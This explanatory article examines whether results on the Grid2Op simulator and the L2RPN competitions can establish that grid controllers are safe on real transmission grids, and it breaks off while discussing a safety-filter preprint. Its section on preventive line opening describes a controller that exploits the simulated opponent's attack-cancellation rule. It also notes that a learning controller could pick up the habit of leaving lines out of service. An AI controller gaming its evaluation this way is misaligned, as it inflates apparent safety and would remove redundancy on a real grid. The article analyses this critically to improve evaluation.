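# Why results on one power-grid simulator do not establish safety on real grids, and what a safety argument would have to show

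## How a transmission grid is operated and what Grid2Op simulates

Grid2Op is an open-source simulator in which a computer program runs a high-voltage electricity grid in place of human operators. It was created by RTE, which runs the French transmission grid. Since 2020 it has been the platform for Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that began in 2019 on an earlier simulator. The organisers run each submitted controller through simulated weeks of changing demand, wind and sunshine, with line outages, and score it on how long it keeps the grid running and at what cost. Most published work on automated grid operation uses Grid2Op, and the leading controllers now keep its simulated grids running through most of their test weeks. How far that success would carry over to a real grid depends on how real grids work and which parts of them the simulator includes.

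### Lines, limits and the control room

A transmission grid carries electricity over long distances, from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the transformers where lower-voltage distribution networks take over. Its lines run at 100,000 to 765,000 volts, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). The transmission system operator, or operator for short, is the organisation that runs the grid. Its staff watch the grid from a control room day and night.

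Lines meet at substations, where every line, generator and consumer connects to one of several busbars, the metal conductors that serve as common connection points. A substation is a single electrical node when all its equipment is on linked busbars. The operator can split it into two nodes by moving some of the equipment to a second busbar and separating the two busbars, which makes power take different routes through the surrounding network.

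Nobody can send power down a chosen line, because the flows depend on where generators feed power in, where consumers take it out, and how the lines connect. Engineers calculate these flows and the grid's voltages with a method called power flow, which assumes the grid is in a steady state. The full version, AC power flow, solves nonlinear equations in active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which sustains the electric and magnetic fields in the equipment and largely governs voltage. The DC approximation is linear and much faster, but it leaves out reactive power, voltage variation and losses.

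Operators have to keep line currents, voltages and frequency within limits. Current heats a line, so every line has a thermal limit, above which it may sag towards the ground or be damaged. Line loading is the current divided by that limit, and a line with a loading above 1 is overloaded. Voltage has to stay within a set range at every substation. It depends on local conditions, so a shortage of reactive power in one region lowers the voltage there. Frequency, 50 hertz in Europe, is the same across the whole interconnected grid and depends on the balance between generation and demand. When demand exceeds generation, the rotating machines slow down and the frequency falls.

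These processes run at very different speeds. A protection relay, the device that detects a fault and orders a circuit breaker to open, typically reacts within tens of milliseconds, and the breaker takes a few tens of milliseconds more. When a large power station disconnects, frequency starts to fall immediately. The inertia of the remaining machines slows the fall, automatic reserves respond over the next seconds (in continental Europe they must be fully active within 30 seconds), and slower reserves take over within minutes. Generators regulate their own voltage in about a second, while transformers that correct voltage by changing their winding ratio take tens of seconds or more. Lines heat slowly enough that a moderately overloaded one can often run for minutes before it becomes dangerous. This gives operators time to act, since they need minutes to notice an overload, study the remedies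 and order one of them.

The two main remedies are topology actions and redispatch. A topology action switches a line in or out, or changes which busbar a piece of equipment connects to. Redispatch changes the output of power stations, for instance by lowering generation on one side of an overloaded line and raising it on the other. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that producers want payment for redispatch, whereas a topology action costs next to nothing. But topology actions are hard to choose because there are so many combinations. The 2020 competition grid had more than 70,000 discrete actions available at each step. Optimisation methods that include every possible connection scale badly, so operators often rely on experience. This is why there is interest in controllers that learn to find good configurations or search for them.

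### N-1 security

Operators keep the grid within its current limits and also aim for N-1 security, which means the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single component on a defined list.

Suppose three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 130 MW, carry 300 MW between two regions. Each line carries 100 MW, a loading of 0.77. If one line fails, the other two carry 150 MW each, a loading of 1.15. The grid is therefore within its limits but not N-1 secure. To secure it, the operator has to redispatch 40 MW to reduce the transfer to 260 MW, the most that two lines can carry, even though the failure will probably not happen today. The operator may instead keep a remedy ready for use after the failure, but only if the two remaining lines can carry 150 MW each until the remedy takes effect.

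In a real, meshed network the lines differ and the flow redistributes unevenly, so the check requires a separate calculation for each outage on the list. This is usually a power flow, which computes the state the grid would settle into after the outage. It assumes that the grid reaches that state, which is false in cases of dynamic instability.

The basic Grid2Op rules do not require N-1 security. Van der Sar and colleagues call this an N-0 setting, in which a controller fails only if the grid breaks down. Many competition environments add a simulated opponent that disconnects lines without warning. This penalizes some insecure states, but only when the opponent happens to disconnect the line that matters. A controller could leave the three lines at 300 MW all week without a recorded failure.

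### One step in the simulator

Grid2Op advances in steps, which are five minutes long in the competitions. One simulated run is called an episode. The 2026 edition of L2RPN is part of AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions*, three contests on power grids, railways and air traffic. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, who entered the 2026 edition, give the rule values used below in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026). The competition grid has 118 buses (electrical nodes), 186 lines and 62 generators in three control regions, and an episode lasts one week, or 2,016 steps.

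At the start of each step, the controller receives an observation containing the output of every generator, the demand at every consumption point, the flow and loading of every line, the busbar each piece of equipment is connected to, planned maintenance, and a forecast for the next hour. The controller then takes an action. It may switch lines, reassign busbars, redispatch generators, hold wind or solar plants below what the weather allows (curtailment), or charge and discharge storage. In each region, it may reconfigure at most one substation and switch at most one line per step.

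The environment then moves to the next values of demand and generation and calculates new generator outputs. If no set of outputs satisfies both the request and the physical limits of the generators, the episode ends. Otherwise the environment applies the switching, including maintenance and any outage the opponent has caused, and solves a power flow. If the solver finds no solution, Grid2Op treats this as a grid failure and ends the episode.

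The environment then applies line protection. It immediately trips any line with a loading above 2. For a line with a loading between 1 and 2, it adds one to an overload counter, which returns to zero as soon as the overload clears, and it trips the line when the counter exceeds 3. After any trip, the environment solves the power flow again and repeats the check until no further line has to trip (Grid2Op documentation). A cascade can therefore run its full course within one step, as a series of steady states, and the controller receives only the result. Finally, the environment updates the counters and cooldowns and issues the next observation. A cooldown prevents the controller from acting on the same line or substation again for three steps.

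Under these rules, when one of the three lines is lost, the other two rise to a loading of 1.15 and their counters start. The controller has three actions to bring the loading down. If it fails, both lines trip on the fourth consecutive overloaded step, fifteen minutes after the first. If only one of them tripped, the other would carry 300 MW, a loading of 2.3, and would trip immediately. In the simulator, a line trips after the same fifteen minutes whether its loading is 1.05 or 1.95. A real conductor heats faster at higher current, so a real operator would have far less time at 1.95.

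An episode is complete if the grid survives to the last step. Under the L2RPN rules, it ends early if a substation loses any of its consumption, so the simulation does not cover how far a blackout would spread or how long the operator would need to restore supply.

All these values vary by environment. Grid2Op's *Parameters* page lists a default overload allowance of two steps instead of three, a cooldown of zero, and a limit of one substation and one line changed on the whole grid per step. A line that protection has tripped stays out for ten steps. Users can change all of these settings and can also switch off overload trips. Survival rates from two environments are therefore not comparable until someone has compared the settings.

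### Learning, and trying an action first

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in which situation. At step t it observes a state s_t, uses its policy to choose an action a_t, receives a numerical reward r_t, and observes the next state. Training adjusts the policy, usually the weights of a neural network, to raise the expected sum of rewards E[Σ γ^t r_t], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The program can learn without equations for the grid, but it needs an enormous number of trial runs, many of which end in blackout, so it has to train in a simulator. The designer chooses the reward. If a hazard never occurs in the simulator, it never lowers the reward, so training does not teach the policy to avoid it.

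Grid2Op lets a controller simulate a candidate action on a forecast of the next step and check the predicted flows before committing to it. Most successful controllers use this forward simulation rather than relying on learning alone. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' own account, reports that all of the top ten teams in both tracks of the later of the two 2020 competitions used it. Some controllers rely on it almost entirely. The one that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in 2026 generates candidates with optimisation methods and stored configurations, simulates most of them two steps ahead, and picks the best. When they tried adding learned components, they found no detectable benefit.

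Under the rules, the forward simulation uses forecasts of demand and generation and leaves out unannounced outages. In the usual set-up, it solves the same equations, for the same grid data, as the environment used to evaluate the action. (The Grid2Op documentation notes, in a part still marked as unfinished, that the two models can differ.) Its prediction is therefore correct by construction, apart from forecast errors and unannounced outages. On a real grid, the model's prediction can also differ from how the equipment behaves. This model error can have any number of causes, such as a wrong line parameter, a neighbouring grid in an unexpected state, or a generator that does not follow its instructions.

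### What the simulator contains

The table follows the documentation for the standard set-up. The current release, 1.12.6 of October 2026, uses the open-source solver PandaPower by default. According to the Grid2Op project page, users can replace the solver, the actions and the observations, so some omissions are due to the usual configuration rather than the framework.

| Process | Grid2Op's part | Detail |
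|---|---|---|
| Line flows and voltages | Computes | One steady state per step, by AC power flow unless the user selects DC |
| Line overload protection | Computes | Overload counter and immediate-trip threshold, with a new power flow after each trip |
| Generator output and ramp limits | Computes | An impossible request can end the episode |
| Voltage control | Handles for the controller | Voltage targets for generators come from the input data or a built-in voltage controller |
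| Balance of generation and demand | Handles for the controller | The input series balance in advance; the environment adjusts generators to keep the balance after redispatch |
| Measurement of the grid's state | Handles for the controller | The standard observation is complete and free of noise; a noisy version is optional |
| Frequency, inertia and reserves | Omits | Frequency is not among the observed quantities |
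| Events between two steady states | Omits | A user could attach a solver that simulates them |
| Protection against faults, low voltage or abnormal frequency | Omits | The protection step checks line currents only |
| Switching that fails or comes late | Omits | A permitted topology action takes full effect at the next step |

Grid2Op's AC power flow computes a voltage at every substation, and the controller can read it. But the controller cannot set voltage targets, and a low voltage does not by itself disconnect anything. It counts against the controller only indirectly, by raising currents or leaving the power flow without a solution.

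To balance generation and consumption, every power-flow calculation needs at least one generator, called the slack, to supply whatever the other inputs leave missing, mainly the losses in the lines. The equations do not limit how fast the slack's output changes, so it could change faster than a real power station's can. Grid2Op did not check for this before version 1.11.0. According to its parameter page, later versions offer a check that is off by default. A real grid would cover the same shortfall with reserves, and its frequency would change while they responded.

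Grid2Op's *Observation* page distinguishes complete observations, in which the controller sees everything on the grid exactly, from noisy ones. According to the Grid2Op source code, the noisy version adds random errors to power flows, currents and other readings to imitate imperfect sensors. Real control rooms depend on a state estimator, software that infers the most plausible state of the grid from incomplete and sometimes contradictory measurements. Krame Kadurha and colleagues list one among the things their controller would need for deployment. Small random errors are also easier to handle than a breaker that is reported closed when it is open, which gives the controller a wrong picture of how the grid is connected.

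The demand and generation series come from outside the simulator. They describe what consumers would use and generators would produce if the grid had unlimited capacity. Chronix2Grid, a library from the grid operator RTE, typically generates them. For the 2022 edition, Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, 2022) used it to produce 32 years of synthetic training scenarios from consumption and weather data in RTE's studies and the characteristics of the generators and the grid.

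Researchers normally test a controller on series not used in training. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), for example, uses 1,004 series of 28 days each on a 14-substation grid and holds back a tenth of them. In the 2020 competition, the organisers drew validation and test data from the same statistical distribution. One track varied the share of renewable energy and tested entrants on an undisclosed mix, but they knew the share would be between 10 and 30 per cent. Such tests can show whether a controller has merely memorised its training data, but not how it would handle kinds of days that the generating software never produces.

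The standard set-up also lets one controller observe and control the entire grid. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) note in *MARL2Grid-TR* that real grid control is often decentralised, so they built a benchmark with several controllers.

### The competitions and their score

The L2RPN series has grown harder with each redesign. The 2019 edition used a 14-bus grid and allowed only topology actions. In 2020, the series introduced a grid of 36 substations with planned maintenance, then added the opponent, redispatch and the full 118-bus grid. The 2021 edition rewarded controllers for raising an alarm to a human operator before a failure, and the 2022 edition added batteries and a nearly carbon-free mix of power stations. The series had broad backing. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020), the white paper for that year's challenge, lists contributors from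 RTE, the American research institute EPRI, Google Brain and a laboratory of China's State Grid.

The score runs from −100 to 100. According to Marot and colleagues, a controller in 2020 scored −100 for a blackout at the start, 0 for matching a controller that does nothing, 80 for completing the scenario, and 100 for completing it with a further 20 per cent saving in operating cost. The leaderboard showed the mean over 24 test weeks. The winner of the track with the opponent scored 59.26, well short of the 80 for completing a week, which suggests that it failed to prevent a blackout in a fair number of the weeks.

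The 2026 edition combines two such scales, with operating cost making up 80 per cent of the score and the use of available renewable energy 20 per cent. On the cost scale, doing nothing scores 0, as before, and 80 is the score for a policy that only reconnects lines, run on a grid without overload protection.

The score mixes survival with money, so it should not be read as a measure of safety. Under the 2022 formula, the cost of a blackout is the electricity left to supply until the end of the scenario, multiplied by its price, so a collapse in the last hour of the week costs far less than one on the first day. Score and survival can also move in opposite directions, as they did in the 2026 results. The controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 184 of 208 weeks in the validation phase and scored 72.93. In the final test it completed 189 of 208 but scored 64.39, for reasons they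 have not yet isolated. The number of failed weeks is more useful for judging safety, although it gives equal weight to every way of failing.

### Two claims

People might use results like these to support two different claims about a real grid. The first is that a controller can run the grid unsupervised, meaning that no person approves its actions before they take effect and supply is at least as reliable as it was under human operators. The second is that the controller is guaranteed safe, meaning that it keeps the grid within its limits in every state and condition its makers vouch for, and after every disturbance on an agreed list.

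Whether a controller can run a grid unsupervised depends on how often it fails. Occasional failures are acceptable, as they are with human operators, so the natural evidence is a record of performance on that grid, long enough to include the rare bad days. A safety guarantee allows no failures, so a single counterexample refutes it. No number of completed episodes can establish a guarantee, because the untested states always outnumber the tested ones. It requires a proof about a mathematical model, and someone must also show that the real grid stays close enough to that model.

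Either claim can hold without the other. Human operators have kept grids running for decades without proof that their decisions are safe. A grid whose controller has a correct proof about steady-state line flows could still suffer a blackout that starts with a voltage or frequency problem.

The 2026 controller lost 19 weeks, which rules out a guarantee for it even inside the simulator and under the simulator's rules. Those losses do not settle whether it could run a real grid. The test weeks contain far more sudden outages than an ordinary week would, which makes the simulator harsher than reality, but the omissions in the table make it gentler in other ways. No one can tell from the score how far these differences offset each other.

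The people closest to the benchmark have mostly aimed for something more modest than unsupervised control. Marot and colleagues foresaw a recommender system for operators, and *RL2Grid* (2025), a later benchmark on the same kind of task, concludes from its baseline results that handling real systems will require new methods. An operator using a recommender can reject an action that looks fine in the model if they know that a line is behaving oddly. If the controller runs unsupervised, that knowledge must already be in the controller or in whatever checks its actions.

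## Two benchmark studies with sudden line outages

Controllers in Grid2Op do much worse when lines go out without warning. How much worse depends on which lines the simulated opponent can hit, how often and for how long, which the designers of each environment decide. On a small grid, van der Sar and colleagues found that controllers that completed most episodes without an opponent completed none with one. On the 2026 competition grid, Krame Kadurha and colleagues prevented most of the outages by keeping certain lines open. This worked because of a rule for how that opponent starts its attacks.

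### How the simulated opponent chooses and times outages

The opponents in these two studies follow fixed random rules, and they neither plan ahead nor learn from what the controller does. They are much simpler than an adversary that looks for the weakest point of the grid, which is what the word "opponent" suggests.

Van der Sar and colleagues reused an opponent that Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof (2023) had designed for a grid of 14 substations and 20 lines in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control*. Twice a day, the opponent disconnects one line for exactly four hours, so a line is out for a third of the time. It picks the line uniformly at random from a list of five, which Manczak and colleagues kept short so that the grid would remain possible to operate. An N-1 list on a real grid would normally cover every line. The opponent therefore tests outages that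 are more frequent than on a real grid but affect fewer lines, since the other 15 go out only if they are overloaded.

The 2026 competition has a more elaborate opponent on its 118-bus grid. It attacks the three regions separately, choosing from lists of 6, 10 and 6 lines, 22 of the grid's 186 lines in total. Before the week starts, it draws a hidden schedule of attacks for each region. The gaps between attacks follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 30 hours, so the chance of a new attack at each step does not depend on how long ago the last one ended. Attacks last two hours on average. When one is due, the opponent ranks the n lines on the region's list from the least loaded (k = 0) to the most loaded (k = n − 1) and picks one with a probability proportional to 4^(k/(n−1)). The most loaded line is therefore four times as likely to be disconnected as the least loaded, with probabilities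 of 30 and 7.5 per cent on a list of six lines.

Each region can have only one attack at a time. A single event cannot take out several neighbouring lines in either environment, though a storm or a busbar fault can do so on a real grid.

The 2026 opponent cancels an attack if any line on the region's list is out of service, for whatever reason. Cancelling leaves its countdown unchanged, so at the next step it takes the next attack from the schedule and cancels that one too if a line is still out, and so on until the schedule is empty. Attacks are nominally 32 hours apart, so a region has about five a week. If a line is out when the first attack is due and stays out for another half hour, the opponent can therefore cancel all the attacks in that region for the rest of the week.

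### A 14-substation grid that no controller survived

Van der Sar and colleagues ran their experiments on Grid2Op's current 14-substation environment, in which an episode lasts 28 days, or 8,064 steps. The controllers could reconfigure substations, and a fixed rule reconnected lines that had gone out. The learned controllers were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In the tables, PPO means a controller trained without the opponent, and PPO* means one trained with it. The researchers trained each type five times with different random seeds, tested every controller with and without the opponent on episodes held back from training, and reported the averages.

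They compared these with two controllers that do not learn. One takes no action. The other, called greedy, tries every permitted action in the forward simulation and chooses the one that gives the lowest maximum line loading at the next step.

The greedy and learned controllers act only when the most loaded line exceeds an activation threshold, normally a loading of 0.95. Van der Sar and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, and varied them separately in training and testing. Without the opponent, a threshold of 0.99 in both training and testing gave the best results of these combinations.

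| Controller | Episodes completed, no opponent | Steps survived, no opponent | Episodes completed, with opponent | Steps survived, with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 20.9% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Greedy, threshold 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 9.0% |
| PPO, threshold 0.95 | 78.6% | 87.3% | 0% | 4.7% |
| PPO, threshold 0.99 | 92.6% | 97.1% | 0% | 4.8% |
| PPO*, threshold 0.95 | 35.4% | 57.9% | 0% | 5.7% |
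| PPO*, threshold 0.99 | 68.0% | 81.0% | 0% | 7.0% |

With the threshold at 0.99, PPO controllers completed 92.6 per cent of episodes without the opponent. With the opponent, the same controllers completed none and survived 4.8 per cent of the steps, or about 32 hours out of 28 days, which is long enough for two or three outages.

These controllers had been trained without sudden outages, but training with the opponent helped only a little. At the same threshold, PPO* survived 7.0 per cent of the steps, about two days, and it did much worse than PPO when there was no opponent. Extending the standard PPO* training from 100,000 to 500,000 interactions brought no lasting gain. Van der Sar and colleagues then combined the design choices that had worked best separately, and the resulting controller survived 8.6 per cent of the steps.

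The greedy controller, which does not learn, did slightly better than that. When van der Sar and colleagues restricted it to nine hand-picked substation configurations, it survived 9.9 per cent of the steps, which was the longest of any controller they tested against the opponent but still less than three days on average.

When no controller survives in an environment, the failures are weak evidence about learning. The controllers may have been trained badly, or the opponent may create situations that no permitted action can resolve. Researchers could test this by searching for a sequence of actions that survives, with the outage schedule known in advance. If even that search failed, the cause would be the environment, and more training could not fix it.

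The results for the nine configurations also show that testing only without outages can lead a designer to reject an option that performs slightly better when outages occur. Without the opponent, the greedy controller completed only 19 per cent of episodes with the nine configurations, compared with all episodes with the larger standard set. The greedy controller and both types of learned controller did slightly better with the nine configurations than with the standard set when the opponent was present.

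#### The same opponent on an older version of the grid

Manczak and colleagues had used their opponent on an earlier version of the 14-substation environment. The greedy controller again completed no episodes, but their best learned controller, which picks a substation and then a configuration for it, survived 64 per cent of the steps on average, more than five times as many as the greedy one. On the newer version, learned controllers did worse than the greedy one, although van der Sar and colleagues had modelled their standard PPO controller on one from the earlier study.

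There are several possible reasons for the gap between 64 and 6 per cent. The two versions use different grid data, and Manczak and colleagues had adjusted the lines' thermal limits. Their environment also tripped a line immediately at a loading of 1.5 instead of 2, although this should have made survival harder. They trained each type of controller 12 times and tested the one that did best on a separate validation set, whereas van der Sar and colleagues averaged over all five of their runs. Picking the best run can make a large difference, because the 12 runs of the winning method fell into two groups, one much weaker than the other. However, it probably does not explain the whole gap, because even averaged over all 12 runs, most types of controller trained with outages reached about half the reward they reached without them.

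Van der Sar and colleagues warn that results may differ because the older version is outdated. It is unclear which difference matters most, but the comparison shows that the opponent's rules, the number of substations and the learning algorithm are not enough to predict a survival rate.

#### Outages that the grid can take

De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, tested which outages the older version could withstand by disconnecting one line for a whole day and letting a greedy controller run the grid. The controller completed almost every day when the line was on the high-voltage side. When it was one of the transformers linking the two sides, the controller completed between 68 and 97 per cent of days, except for one transformer whose loss leaves no valid grid. For most lines on the low-voltage side,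 the controller failed almost every day.

De Jong and colleagues gave their opponent a list of six lines that excludes transformers and these low-voltage lines, whereas three of the five connections on Manczak and colleagues' list are transformers. De Jong and colleagues also ended each episode after one day and returned every substation to its standard configuration overnight. Under these conditions, a controller that did nothing completed 46.6 per cent of days, and the greedy controller completed 81.8 per cent.

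They also built a controller that takes N-1 security into account. When a line is heavily loaded, this controller simulates each possible action together with the loss of each line on a list. Among the actions that would leave no line overloaded, it picks the one with the lowest loading after the worst of these losses. It completed 92.4 per cent of days, and a hybrid of a trained neural network and simulation checks completed 95.2 per cent. Preparing for outages helps, at least when the grid can survive them.

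These figures look far better than van der Sar and colleagues' zero, but much of the difference comes from episode length. If days were independent, a controller that completes 81.8 per cent of one-day episodes would complete 0.4 per cent of 28-day episodes (0.818^28). A controller that completes 92.4 per cent would complete about 11 per cent, and one that completes 95.2 per cent would complete about a quarter. These figures are only rough, because heatwaves and cold spells last longer than a day and so real days are not independent. Still, a controller that loses a simulated grid once every two weeks scores above 90 per cent on one-day episodes and close to zero on a test of several months.

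In van der Sar and colleagues' experiment, a completion rate of 92.6 per cent without outages did not indicate how the controllers would handle outages. But the experiment does not show that learned controllers in general cannot handle them. Van der Sar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest repeating the tests with a more balanced opponent.

### A controller that prevents outages by opening lines

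The best controllers usually survive on the 2026 competition grid. Forward simulations guide the controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues, but they leave out unannounced outages, so the controller also includes a component called preventive withholding. This component keeps one attackable line disconnected in each of the three regions, and the opponent then cancels its attacks in those regions.

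Krame Kadurha and colleagues chose the three lines in advance, looking for those whose removal gave the lowest average peak loading across a range of grid states. They excluded any line whose removal would split the grid or leave another attackable line as the only link between two parts of it. During the week, the controller opens the chosen lines as soon as the highest loading on the grid is no more than 0.95. It does not simulate this first, so it may open a line when that is unsafe. A second part of the component delays reconnecting a line as long as nothing is overloaded and that line is the only attackable one out in its region.

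#### Why an open line can cost redundancy

Opening a line is an ordinary topology action that can relieve an overload elsewhere. Here its purpose is to stop the simulated attacks. On a real grid, opening the line would not bring that benefit, but it would still take the line out of service.

Suppose the three parallel lines from the previous section, each with a limit of 130 MW, carry 200 MW in total. Each line then carries 67 MW, a loading of 0.51. If one fails, the other two carry 100 MW each, a loading of 0.77, so the grid is N-1 secure. When a controller instead opens one of the lines on purpose, the other two also run at 0.77, within their limits, but the grid is no longer N-1 secure. If one of them then fails, the last line has to carry all 200 MW, a loading of 1.54, and protection will trip it unless the controller relieves it in time.

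If the three lines were the attackable lines of one region, the benchmark would not penalize this, because the opponent would not attack the other two while the first was open. On a real grid, lightning can hit a line whether or not another is already open. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker able to target another line could exploit the lost redundancy, and they state in their abstract that the component depends on the benchmark's specific attack protocol.

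#### How much of the performance depends on it

Krame Kadurha and colleagues measured the effect of each component by switching it off and rerunning the same 764 simulated weeks with the same random seeds. The table shows the components with the clearest effects, followed by three simple controllers for comparison. OptimCVXPY is an existing optimisation program that adjusts generators, storage and curtailment using the DC approximation.

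| Controller | Weeks completed, of 764 | Completed only with the component | Completed only without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | | |
| Without OptimCVXPY | 631 | 89 | 14 |
| Without opening lines | 679 | 60 | 33 |
| Without its own dispatch optimisation | 682 | 43 | 19 |
| Without the longer-range check on risky actions | 688 | 34 | 16 |
| Without preparation for planned outages | 689 | 23 | 6 |
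| Do nothing | 152 | | |
| Only reconnect lines | 92 | | |
| OptimCVXPY alone | 70 | | |

With the line openings switched off, the number of attacks that took place rose from 62 to 2,378, and the number of completed weeks fell from 706 to 679. The controller completed 60 weeks only with the openings and 33 only without them. If the openings made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the benefit is probably real. Opening lines can also do harm, as the 33 weeks show, although some of those weeks may have turned out differently because the attacks were different.

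Most of the controller's performance comes from components other than the openings. Without the openings, it faced about three attacks per week on average and still completed 89 per cent of the weeks, compared with 20 per cent for a baseline that did nothing. Removing OptimCVXPY reduced the number of completed weeks by 75, nearly three times the reduction from removing the openings.

By itself, though, OptimCVXPY completed only 70 weeks, mostly because it chose physically impossible generator changes, which made the simulator end the episode. The full controller checks OptimCVXPY's actions in simulation before applying them. The good results come from this combination of optimisation and simulation, which does not depend on the cancellation rule.

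The rule still gave the controller some help in the 679 weeks it completed. Krame Kadurha and colleagues switched off the opening of lines but left the delay on reconnections in place. When an attack had taken out a line, the controller could leave it out as long as nothing was overloaded, which blocked further attacks in that region. Three attacks per week is well below the roughly 16 that the three schedules nominally contain, but the benchmark also rejects some attacks for other reasons, and some weeks ended early. Nobody knows how many weeks the controller would complete if the opponent attacked regardless of open lines, but the number is probably below 679.

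Second, the openings matter more when one counts failures. The full controller failed in 58 weeks, compared with 85 without the openings, so the openings prevented about a third of the failures. The difference between 92 and 89 per cent may be small for a competition, but cutting failures by a third is a large effect in a safety argument, and that reduction would not occur on a real grid.

#### The final test

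Krame Kadurha and colleagues used the competition's validation phase to decide which components to keep, running 33 evaluations of 14 versions. In the final test, on 208 weeks that the competitors had not seen, their controller completed 189 weeks (91 per cent) and scored 64.39. It had completed 92 per cent in the local runs, so it was not simply tuned to particular weeks of demand and weather. But the final test used the same grid and the same kind of opponent, so it could not show whether the controller was tuned to the opponent's rules.

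The local runs and the competition platform differed in one unintended way. The controller estimates how flows shift when a line opens or a generator changes its output, using sensitivity factors that depend on how the grid is connected. In the local runs, the program recalculated these factors for the current connections at every step. On the platform, it took them from a copy of the environment that the platform never advanced, so it used the factors for the initial connections all week. The controller still performed well, probably because it checks the candidates it finds with these factors in a full AC simulation before using them. On a real grid, that simulation could also be out of date.

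The competition also included a retraining step, which shows how unreliable a comparison based on a few weeks can be. The controller compared its three chosen lines with an alternative set on ten scenarios. In the validation phase, the alternative scored 16.5 points higher, so the controller adopted it, but the score on the 208 validation weeks rose by only 0.78 points, which is within the range of chance. In the final phase, the same alternative scored 4.2 points lower, so the controller kept the original lines.

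### What a score on one environment measures

A test environment can also be too easy to show whether a controller has learned much. The GridMind project trained a controller to correct voltages on a 14-bus test grid by choosing voltage set points for the generators. Thayer and Overbye re-examined the experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) and found that two combinations of set points were enough to solve every scenario. A program could have achieved a perfect result by using those two combinations, having learned almost nothing about the grid. Without this check, the result would look like evidence of a general skill.

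Van der Sar and colleagues' results without the opponent support the same conclusion, though less strongly. A controller that observed only the line loadings, and not generation, demand or how the grid was connected, completed 92.8 per cent of episodes. The standard controller, which observed all of these, completed 78.6 per cent. The combined design described above, when trained and tested without outages, completed 94 per cent and used seven substation configurations on average. When there are no sudden line outages, keeping this grid running apparently requires a few good configurations and a rule for when to use them. That may be valuable on a real grid too, but it is much less than a general ability to operate one.

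Baselines are the simplest protection against misreading such results. A task is too easy to show that a controller has learned much if doing nothing or applying a fixed setting succeeds, and it is impossible if every controller fails, including a search with perfect information. In the 2026 environment, doing nothing completes a fifth of the weeks and the full controller completes more than nine tenths, so the environment can distinguish good controllers from bad ones under its own rules.

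Those rules can still turn a helpful action into a harmful one. After an outage, a real operator normally wants the line back in service as soon as possible. Reconnecting lines also helped on the 14-substation grid with the opponent. When van der Sar and colleagues switched off the rule that reconnects lines, their learned controllers survived only about half as many steps. On the 2026 grid, however, a controller that only reconnected lines completed 92 weeks, while one that did nothing completed 152. Krame Kadurha and colleagues recorded 3,513 attacks against the reconnecting controller and 1,226 against the other, because each reconnection opened the region to attack again. A program that learns by trial and error on the 2026 grid could therefore learn to leave lines out of service. Because that is the right choice in the benchmark, no one could tell from the program's score that it had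 learned a bad habit for a real grid.

Testing on more environments, such as the wider set of tasks in *RL2Grid* or the decentralised control in *MARL2Grid-TR*, helps to expose habits of this kind. A method that does well on all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one grid. But if all the environments share a rule, such as complete and exact observations, testing on more of them cannot show whether a controller depends on that rule.

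Changing the rules on purpose is more informative. In the 2026 environment, researchers could let the opponent attack regardless of whether any lines are already open, or let it hit any of the 186 lines, and rerun the same controller without retuning it. Krame Kadurha and colleagues propose a harder test, in which adversaries choose when and where to attack to cause the most damage. If completions held up, the case for the controller would be much stronger. The size of any sharp drop would show how much of the score came from the rules.

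A score on one environment therefore measures how well a controller handles one grid model, one way of generating demand and weather, and one opponent, under one set of rules. It supports comparisons between controllers under identical conditions, and the paired runs of Krame Kadurha and colleagues are a good example. It does not give the failure rate to expect on a real grid, even one with the same layout, because the simulator's designers chose how often and in what pattern outages occur. Applying the result to a real grid would require comparing those choices with the grid's own outage records and showing that the controller's performance does not depend on the differences.

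## A controller whose safety filter relies on the simulator

A designer can add a safety filter, which some papers call a shield, to check each of a policy's actions before it reaches the grid, instead of relying on the policy's test record. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, April 2026), a single-author preprint, adds one to a learned controller in Grid2Op. It calls safety a "runtime invariant", meaning a property that holds at every step no matter what the policy proposes, and reports that the controller worked on a larger grid without retraining. In the preprint's tests, the filter helped the controller survive longer on a small grid, but line loadings still rose above the limit that the filter should enforce. On the larger grid, every version of the controller survived, including those without a filter.

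### How the filter works

A safety filter has three parts, according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026). A monitor decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy supplies a safe alternative, and an intervention rule determines when the alternative replaces the proposal. None of them depends on how the policy proposing the actions works. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) explains that a shield needs only the inputs and outputs it monitors, a simplified model of the environment, and the safety requirements. Engineers can therefore examine a fairly simple program instead of a neural network, but they have to supply a model of when each action is unsafe.

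Malik trained the policy, a neural network with two hidden layers, using PPO on Grid2Op's grid of 14 substations and 20 lines. At each step the policy proposes an action ã_t. The filter runs one forward simulation to predict the loading of every line at the next step, and it accepts the action only if the highest predicted loading is at most a threshold ρ_max. Otherwise it applies its fallback.

The preprint models the grid as s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t, w_t), where w_t stands for disturbances such as changes in demand and forced line outages. But the formula for the check uses f(s_t, ã_t), without w_t. An accepted action is therefore safe at the next step if the simulation is accurate and nothing unexpected happens.

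The main text and the appendix disagree about several details of the controller:

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Available actions | Disconnect or reconnect lines, redispatch, reconfigure substations | Do nothing, or disconnect one line |
| Highest predicted loading allowed | Typically 1.0 | 0.98 |
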